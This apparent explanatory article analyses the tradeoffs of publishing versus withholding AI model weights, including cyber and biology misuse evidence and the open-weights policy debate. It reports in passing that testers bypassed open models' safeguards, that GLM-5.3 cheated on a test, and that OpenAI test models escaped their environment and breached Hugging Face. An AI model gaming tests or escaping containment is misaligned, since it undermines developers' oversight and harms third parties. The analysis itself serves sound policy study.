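# Risk–risk tradeoffs between releasing and withholding AI model weights

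## Open weights, closed weights and the idea of trading one risk for another

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them through training, which for a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers or more. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, so developers have to decide who may have it. Some publish the file on the internet. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model, and some of the strongest models are used only within the laboratory that trained them.

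Publishing a model's weights and keeping them private both carry risks. Publishing makes it easier for criminals or hostile states to misuse a capable model, and harder for the developer to stop the misuse. Keeping the weights private can leave users dependent on a few companies, expose many users to the same failure at once, concentrate power and shut out independent researchers. Scholars of regulation call this kind of choice a risk–risk tradeoff. They developed a way of reasoning about such tradeoffs in the 1990s, for medicines, pesticides and cars, and it applies to model weights with few changes.

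### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights, or trained parameters, of an open-weight model. Most people know the alternative, a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers so that customers receive only its answers. The company sees each request, can refuse it, and can quickly change the model.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the difference between open and closed weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People who download a model's weights can run it privately, without sending data to its maker. They can adapt it to their own task, they pay only for the computing, and nobody else can alter or discontinue their copy. Some safety research also needs the weights, including some of the work of one AISI team.

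Those gains come with corresponding losses for the developer. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users, screen requests with separate filtering programs, repair a safeguard after someone finds a way round it, and withdraw the model altogether. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, because copies then run on machines the developer cannot see. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. People who hold the weights can often undo that training with little effort, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

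Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source, because the standard definition also requires the data recipe. Mozilla, which favours open models, covers sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none of them includes that recipe. A Swiss public consortium, however, has published weights, data and training code together. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. It matters more to researchers who want to know what went into a model.

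Withholding means keeping the weights private, whether the developer sells the model as a service to anyone, shares it with a few users or does not deploy it at all. Arrangements between full release and full secrecy are called structured access, and include staged release that widens over time, a service for vetted users and special access for researchers. Anthropic chose structured access in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, call it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that break into a system through a flaw) from start to finish by itself. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, the company gave trusted defenders access to the model. According to Anthropic, which sells closed models, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software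 before attackers had anything comparable. Glasswing was still a form of withholding, because Anthropic kept the weights throughout.

### Target risks and countervailing risks

The vocabulary for such choices comes from Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies in health and environmental policy. They called the danger a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger it creates or increases a countervailing risk. Putting less chlorine in drinking water, for instance, may lower the risk of cancer but raise the risk of infection. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener compared regulators to doctors, whose treatments also injure some patients ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care). With model weights, the target risk is mainly the misuse of released models, and the countervailing risks are the side effects of withholding.

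Withholding model weights could produce all four types of countervailing risk that Graham and Wiener identified. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, summarises the types. A risk offset works against the protection that the measure was meant to give. A risk substitution replaces one danger with another. A risk transfer moves the same kind of danger onto other people, and a risk transformation produces a different danger for different people. The type depends on whether the harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people.

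| Type | Kind of harm | People harmed | How withholding might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Companies that would have used the weights to find flaws in their own software lack the tool, and attackers get in through those flaws. |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Companies now safer from attack rely on a hosted model, and an outage stops their work. |
| Transfer | Same | Different | Vetted defenders secure their systems early, and attackers turn to organisations outside the programme. |
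| Transformation | Different | Different | A few developers gain economic and political power at the expense of the wider public. |

The boundaries between these categories depend on how finely one describes a harm. A hospital whose files a criminal has encrypted and a hospital whose hosted model has gone down have both lost a day's work. If one calls both harms "loss of service", the substitution becomes an offset. The distinction between risks to the same people and risks to other people is firmer. It matters in practice because decision-makers seldom hear from those outside their usual constituency, which is one of several reasons why institutions overlook countervailing risks.

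Listing a harm in the table also doesn't show that it is large. Wiener listed his own examples, from oil-spill cleanups to police chases, to show how common such tradeoffs are, but warned that some of the claims were "no doubt exaggerated".

Countervailing risks also differ from the ordinary costs of a rule, a distinction Wiener drew with another hospital comparison. Triage is necessary because care for one patient uses time and money that another needs, whereas side effects would persist even if medicine were free and unlimited. Similarly, a morning shower uses hot water and carries a risk of slipping in the tub, and making the shower cheaper would not reduce that risk. Some analysts convert costs into deaths, reasoning that poorer people die younger, but Wiener argued that this only restates the cost in other units.

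A harm from withholding weights is a countervailing risk, rather than an ordinary cost, if it would remain even if withholding cost nothing. Price is an ordinary cost. At the developers' list prices, one long simulated cyberattack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, against $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An outage that halts a hospital's work is a countervailing risk because it would do the same damage if the service were free. Lost safety benefits are also countervailing risks. Wiener's example is a ban on asbestos, which might prevent cancers but deprive car makers of the best brake lining. Similarly, a software flaw that nobody found because defenders lacked a capable model is a countervailing risk, while a start-up's lost revenue is a cost.

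### How to weigh one against the other

Wiener's clearest case is the airbag. By 1997, according to US road-safety regulator figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. In the framework, passenger-side airbags are a risk transfer because the harm is still death in a car, but the people saved were mostly adults and the people killed were children.

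Wiener showed what a regulator could do about it using a diagram that he and Graham had adapted from economics, the risk protection frontier. One axis measures protection against the target risk, and the other measures protection against the countervailing risk. The frontier is the curve that joins the best combinations achievable with a given level of technology. A weaker airbag moves society along the curve because it kills fewer children but saves fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat moves the whole curve outward, and both groups benefit. Graham and Wiener called this a risk-superior move. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) reports that the airbag problem eased in roughly this way, as regulators had children sit in the back and manufacturers built smarter airbags.

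For model weights, one axis would be protection against misuse and the other protection against the harms of withholding. Permanent secrecy lies towards one end of the curve and unrestricted publication towards the other. It is hard to settle whether Project Glasswing pushed the curve outward or only picked a point between the ends. Defenders got a head start they would not have had under secrecy, and attackers got no weights. But organisations outside the programme had neither the model nor any say in who received it, and some of the protection may have left them worse off.

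Where no such move is available, someone has to choose a point on the curve. Wiener's rule is to maximise the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in the countervailing risk, which he writes as

max(ΔTR − ΔCR).

Suppose, using invented figures, that complete secrecy about a model would prevent 100 units of harm from misuse but cause 70 units of other harm, while vetted access would prevent 80 and cause 20. Vetted access would prevent less harm from misuse but leave people better off overall, with a net reduction in harm of 60 units instead of 30.

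The example also shows why Wiener rejected simpler maxims. "First, do no harm", taken literally, would forbid both policies and leave the misuse untouched. Ignoring side effects would mean choosing secrecy. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had advised busy agencies to ignore them, on the theory that some other agency would deal with them. A third maxim, that a rule should do more good than harm, allows both policies and gives no way to choose between them. Passenger airbags passed that test, saving 164 lives and killing 32 people, while a better design was still possible. So a countervailing risk can change the right decision even when it is much smaller than the target risk.

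The calculation must also subtract ordinary costs. If vetted access in the example cost the equivalent of 65 units to run, it would reduce overall risk but leave society 5 units worse off. Critics had complained that a method which looks only for harmful side effects will always be biased against regulation, so side benefits must be added too. *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation* (Wiener, 2014) gives the full sum as the reduction in target risk, minus countervailing risks, plus side benefits, minus costs. Withholding weights can have side benefits. For example, a developer that keeps its weights private to prevent cyberattacks can also fix the model for every user at once if it gives bad medical advice.

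Because estimating all these quantities takes time and money, Wiener added a second rule, which is to minimise the sum of deliberation costs (the expense and delay of studying side effects) and error costs (the harm that follows from deciding without having studied them). Analysts should stop when the improvement they expect from another round of study no longer justifies the expense and delay. Wiener recognised that nobody can tell whether a remote effect deserves study without already having some idea of its size, and that remote effects are not always smaller than near ones. He thought no formula would solve this problem, and suggested that agencies analyse in stages and learn how well their first guesses predict the fuller result. He also noted that the consequences of delay depend on the rule in force during the study. A slow study prolongs withholding if the developer must wait for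 it to finish before releasing a model, but leaves the target risk unaddressed for longer if the developer may release in the meantime.

Wiener stressed that the framework is not an argument against protection. He was "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he conceded that the data were thin and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules. A side effect may often be worth tolerating. In his 2014 talk, he added that some countervailing risks, like some target risks, are overstated or false alarms. A critic who has found one harm of withholding has shown that ΔCR is greater than zero, but still has to compare it with ΔTR.

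### Marginal risk, the baseline and the present gap

ΔTR is a difference between two states of the world, so calculating it requires specifying both. The baseline is the state against which one compares a decision. For model weights, it includes whatever other developers have released or are about to release. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

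The risk added by releasing a model's weights depends on which open models are already available. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, and that defenders could use the model too. Compared with a world that had no comparable open model, the release added a good deal of risk. A developer that publishes an equally capable model a month later adds far less, because any attacker who wants such a model already has one.

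Countervailing risks also need to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Wiener points out that a toxic-waste cleanup adds to its workers' risk only to the extent that it is more dangerous than the jobs they would otherwise have had. Likewise, an outage of a hosted model counts against withholding the weights only to the extent that the user's own copy would have been more reliable.

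The most useful fact about the baseline is the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score was level with that of Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, so Kimi's had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier flagship open models had similar lags, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days on release and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and its own analysis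 of how long a task models can complete gives 4.4 months.

Open models lag closed ones by somewhat longer in hacking, the ability that worries governments most immediately. In July 2026 AISI put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released in February. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated corporate networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as a closed model from November 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The networks also had no active defenders. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may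 be slightly smaller.

Later measurements agree with that range. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that lag for GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap has broadly held while the level of capability has risen. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June.

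All these figures compare models that the public or outside testers could use. Laboratories have stronger models in-house, so open models are further behind the best that exist. The lag also depends on what other companies choose to release. If Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing weights, the lag would lengthen, and each decision to withhold elsewhere would prevent more misuse than it does now. While they continue, a closed developer delays the spread of a given ability by some months. How much harm that prevents depends on what defenders do with the time. The comparison is different for the developer of the most capable open model, because its own release raises the level of ability that is openly available.

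## The case for withholding the most capable models

A developer that keeps its weights private currently delays the spread of its model's hacking skills by roughly half a year. Advocates of withholding think such delays are worth having because some of the misuse they fear would be catastrophic. They don't oppose open models in general. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere made an early, detailed case for withholding in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of the day arguably lacked the most dangerous abilities. But they expected some later models to have those abilities, and argued that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially".

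Those who favored withholding the most capable models worried about serious physical harm and the disruption of key functions of society. For instance, a model might help someone without expert training obtain a biological weapon, or help a criminal group attack critical infrastructure.

### Why a single misuse might be enough

A developer gives up control of a model by releasing its weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, use the model unobserved and keep it permanently. Seger and colleagues added that recipients can also train new abilities into it. The developer's tests before release therefore cover only the model it published, not what other people will turn it into.

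GLM-5.3 shows how large such gains can be. Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name outside China) made the model solely by training GLM-5.2 further, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, but few criminal groups have Z.ai's staff or computing power, so the example is better evidence about well-funded states than about ordinary criminals.

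Criminals misuse hosted models too. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its own Claude models. Hosting gave the company a chance to catch such users, which a developer that has published its weights does not have. But the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic noticed, so readers cannot tell from it what share the company stopped. A developer that has published its weights also cannot rely on releasing a repaired version, because anyone who wants to exploit a flaw has reason to keep the old one.

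The last premise is that one catastrophic misuse could outweigh a great many ordinary benefits. A few malicious users among millions hardly matter if each can do only ordinary damage, but they matter a great deal if any one of them could cause a disaster. Imagine that a million people hold a model, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it for a mass-casualty attack. The probability that at least one of them does so is

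1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If a company hosts the model instead and stops nine out of ten such attempts, the probability falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why advocates value monitoring even though it is imperfect.

The expected harm of a release also depends on the size of the disaster it could lead to. If a release adds a 1% chance of an attack that would cost a trillion dollars, its expected harm is $10 billion, and its benefits have to exceed that amount. Most of the disagreement is about the 1%, which must be the risk that this particular release adds. Anyone who can choose that number without evidence can use the same calculation to justify withholding almost anything.

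### Pursuing the aims of openness by other means

Seger and colleagues took the benefits of openness seriously and examined three: outsiders can evaluate the model, research moves faster, and control over AI spreads beyond a few companies. They claimed that developers can pursue the same aims with less risk through staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. Governments and developers can also bring more people into decisions about how companies develop and release AI.

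If that claim is right, structured access comes close to what Graham and Wiener called a risk-superior move, because it keeps most of the benefits of release and avoids most of the danger. Seger and colleagues conceded that the alternatives have shortcomings. The alternatives also help only if someone provides them, and a company that keeps its weights private and lets no outside researcher examine the model has restricted access without providing the benefits meant to compensate for it. Seger and colleagues doubted that every developer would act voluntarily, and recommended that governments enforce risk assessments and sharing standards through liability law, licences and fines.

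They also warned against drawing conclusions about models from ordinary open-source software. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders more than attackers, but they expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models improved, partly because fixes for a model are hard to find and never reach every copy.

The recommendation was not permanent, because a model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe to publish once society has better defences or researchers have found safeguards that last. Seger and colleagues therefore asked developers to assess each model, including how others might modify it, and asked the industry to agree standards for releasing each component.

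### Making openness depend on demonstrated safety

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed tiers of access in *Beyond the binary* (July 2025). CFG argues that how open a model is should depend on evidence that it is safe to release, not on ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers in a similar way. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the weights. A model that its developer cannot release safely would stay closed.

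CFG wants government safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It recommends formats such as the safety case, a structured argument that supports each precise claim about a system with evidence. CFG argues that licence terms would not be enough, citing allegations that Chinese researchers had used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

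This standard might be hard for very capable open models to meet. CFG describes research on tamper-resistant safeguards and on removing dangerous knowledge from models, but calls this work early-stage. It also cites evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. If no safeguard survives such changes, a developer can demonstrate safety only by showing that the model is not dangerous even without safeguards. CFG accepts that some models might therefore never qualify for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them, and says this may be the safest course.

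A rule of this kind prevents little misuse if only cautious developers follow it. In CFG's example, Anthropic judged in May 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. CFG acknowledges that these benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. But CFG wants common standards because one company can publish roughly what another has decided to hold back.

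Some open developers have accepted part of this reasoning. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first gave only selected security partners access, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights, and several groups have since tested how much danger the release added.

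### GLM-5.3 and the risk of cyberattacks

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai compared, behind those two.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview in building exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with similar abilities. Anthropic also reported that testers could easily get past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

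Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so outside confirmation matters, and there is a good deal of it for the model's skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues note, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This measure is generous because a scenario counts even if most attempts fail. It suits an attacker who can keep trying, but on a well-defended network each failure risks raising an alarm.

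Irregular also found a danger that exists even when no one intends harm. In separate evaluations, GLM-5.3 repeatedly failed to follow its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it broke the rules of a test to succeed. Each user of a downloaded copy has to correct such a fault on their own.

The finding about safeguards has less independent support, but it is consistent with AISI's tests of GLM-5.3's predecessor and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose safeguards hardly impeded the testing. The strength of the original safeguards may not matter much. Firmer refusal training by Z.ai would have made casual misuse harder, but a determined attacker with the weights could still have undone it.

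It is harder to say how much risk this one release added, because open models overtake each other quickly. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the open model with the strongest hacking skills when Z.ai released it in June. A later CAISI assessment found Kimi K3 ahead of it, GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Each developer could say that a comparable model was only months away. But together the releases have put much stronger attack tools within anyone's reach, so advocates of withholding prefer industry-wide rules to decisions by single companies.

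None of these tests measures real attacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in October that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert wrote that even a leak of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have led to more attacks and been bad for society, but would not have been a disaster. Disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, then followed in a month that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

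Lambert doubts there will be a disaster because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. A criminal would still have had to get people to visit the site. The example supports both sides, since the open model did the part that used to require rare skill but left a part that many criminals already know how to do.

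The October disclosures are weak evidence about open weights in particular. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. Disclosing a flaw also allows someone to repair it.

A month without a major attack is evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but it is very weak evidence about slower harms, because criminals need time to build a new tool into their operations and victims often discover intrusions late. CFG's 2025 warning that the absence of catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety" is too strong if it means that such months count for nothing. As of late 2026, the tests give good reason to believe that open models can do much of the work of a serious cyberattack, but they are not enough to estimate how many more attacks will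 succeed as a result.

### Novices in the laboratory

The case for withholding models depends on the risk of catastrophe, and biological weapons come closer to that than hacking does. The most direct experiment on the biological risk gave a reassuring result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

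The design addresses a weakness of most other evidence. CFG describes a 2025 report in which the research organisation RAND warned that language models were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. But RAND was evaluating the models, and a model that answers questions like an expert does not necessarily enable a beginner to do laboratory work, which depends partly on hands-on skills. Random assignment also means that the novices who had AI help were not just the more able or motivated ones.

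The models may have helped even though the trial found "no significant difference." If the 153 participants were split evenly, each group had about 76 people. On a task that half of the unaided novices complete, the aided group's completion rate would have to be about 22 percentage points higher for a trial of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit, which might still matter if it were spread over many would-be attackers.

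The trial also tested only novices using models from around mid-2025. Someone with a degree in biology might benefit more from the same advice, or might hardly need it. Several generations of models have appeared since then, and the trial cannot rule out that those of late 2026 help novices much more. But if open models trail closed ones by about four months in biology, as they do on general measures, the best open models matched the closed models of mid-2025 around the end of that year. In that case, the trial gives some reason to think that publishing models of that level did not make novices much more dangerous.

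Testers have shown that current open models have dangerous hacking skills, but the harms so far look serious rather than catastrophic. In biology, the possible harm is far greater, but the best experiment found no significant effect, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Advocates of withholding reply that a developer has to decide before the results of the next trial are available, and that a published model can't be withdrawn if those results are bad.

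### Who controls the models that stay closed

Withholding leaves the most capable models with a handful of companies, and its more careful advocates agree that this is a danger. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Advocates of withholding therefore need to consider whether society can limit that power without publishing the weights.

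Their first answer is that a government can regulate a company that hosts a model. It can license the company, make it liable for harm, inspect it and order changes that take effect for every user. It has no comparable control over thousands of private copies. Audits are meant to keep both the company and the regulator honest by giving outside experts enough access to check the developer's claims about its models. The company would also not decide alone who gets access or when a model is safe enough to publish. Seger and colleagues proposed democratic oversight of these decisions, while CFG looks to a network of national safety institutes. CFG also suggests scientific advisory bodies like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews whether advances in chemistry affect the treaty the organisation oversees.

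Critics can object that an audit may show whether a company obeys its rules, but the company can still take its models away from the people who use them. Regulation can also give power to a government that might abuse it. If a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack can outweigh many ordinary benefits of release, so can a 1% chance that a company or a government uses its control of the best models to make itself impossible to remove.

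Much of the answer also depends on institutions that did not exist when advocates first gave it. CFG found in 2025 that company safety frameworks were voluntary and varied widely, and that outsiders could not verify whether developers followed them. Anthropic had not disclosed the specific tests and thresholds behind its judgement of Opus 4, which CFG used as its example of caution.

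## The case for releasing by default

Many people who build and use open models don't trust regulators and auditors to keep a handful of AI companies in check. They want the law to let developers publish weights unless someone shows that a particular model is too dangerous. This default wouldn't require any company to publish weights, and some of its best-known supporters keep their own strongest models private. The most widely endorsed recent statement of the position is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which more than 270 companies and organisations signed.

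### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. American companies were already adopting Chinese open models to save money, and the release revived an argument in Washington about whether to let them.

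Parts of the Trump administration tried to restrict such models in 2025, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. It also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Security agencies considered an advisory discouraging use of the models. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all these efforts, but some of them had since left, and support for a ban was growing again.

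In public, the administration defended open weights and complained about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported, on the day the letter came out, that the administration had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The signatories did not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), but they defended distillation as an ordinary technique and asked for targeted legal action against unlawful copying. If Chinese developers do depend on copying closed models, stopping that copying would lengthen the capability lag without banning any open model.

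A ban on Chinese models would mostly bind people who obey the law. By December 2026, it would have left American businesses that rely on open models almost three months further behind the best closed models, while criminals kept downloading the Chinese ones. The signatories' warning against "premature restrictions" is therefore particularly strong when applied to such a ban, the measure they most feared. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) draws a different lesson from China's lead and wants the US government to make safer American open models a national priority.

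No ban had followed by the autumn. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's August framework for reviewing advanced models before release did not cover open models. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had taken no Entity List action over the alleged copying.

### The letter, claim by claim

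The signatories begin with open-source software, which anyone can study and improve and which supports most of the internet. They infer that openness may make AI more secure too. The comparison works better for innovation than for safety, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can yet find a fault in a model by reading its billions of weights.

Several of the claims are economic. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying to train one. Competition between developers lowers prices, and customers who hold the weights are not locked into one provider. The signatories also recommend small, specialised models for most tasks and the largest only for problems that need them. That advice is sensible, but it weakens their case for releasing the most capable models, which are the ones in dispute. If most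 work needs only modest models, withholding just the strongest would preserve most of these benefits.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Advocates of withholding regard this as the central problem. The signatories deny that it justifies prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability.

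Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in a blog post three days later (described in Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He still opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective. The letter contains no measurements that would settle this disagreement. Attackers may gain more than defenders from the same model where defenders are slow to fix the flaws it finds.

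The signatories also deny that closed models are inherently safe, since outsiders can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with private weights when they escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

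But careful advocates of withholding claim only that a closed model is safer than an equally capable open one, and a single failure of a closed model can't refute that claim. Such a failure does count against the assumption that the leading companies have their models under control. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral about open weights, similarly argues that hobbyists with open models are not spoiling an otherwise safe situation, because nobody yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend).

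The signatories argue that concentration makes closed models more dangerous, because when many organisations depend on a few models, one breach or hidden fault can affect all of them. This countervailing risk depends more on the number of models in use than on whether their weights are public. A dozen competing closed models would also spread the risk, and businesses that all download the same open model share its faults.

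At the end of the letter, the signatories ask policymakers for, among other things, more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and shared datasets and evaluation tools. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but name no ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. Since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, protections that depend on a demonstrated harm may come too late.

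### Who signed and what they stand to gain

The first-day version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face. That day, Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and described them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave the total as 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put it at more than 270 a day later. Microsoft has since stopped adding names, and the final list includes Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

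Most of the big signatories have a commercial reason to want open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, so users of open models could become more important customers for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, which customers need whether a model is open or closed. Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, gains from cheaper models and the freedom to customise them. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

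OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because OpenAI sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may be worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market, citing security. Signing was also easy, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

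Anthropic's refusal to sign also fits its commercial interests. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source in Axios' account of the dispute over Chinese models said leading laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months. Anthropic says it has never advocated such a ban.

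Financial interests don't make either side's arguments false, but they limit how much the number of signatures can prove. Two hundred companies that expect to profit from cheap models share a reason to sign, so their signatures shouldn't be counted as independent judgements about safety. The non-profit signatories, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, don't have the same financial motive, though they have long championed open software.

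### Renting from a few firms

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, gives a fuller argument than the letter. Ben Brooks, who wrote it, is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and, according to AI Frontiers' author page, previously led public policy for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Brooks was responding to decisions by OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-OSS, partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and two days later released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Meta, which had long championed open models, had delayed its largest one and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. Brooks saw an unspoken consensus forming that developers could publish the weights of models behind the frontier but should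 keep frontier models closed.

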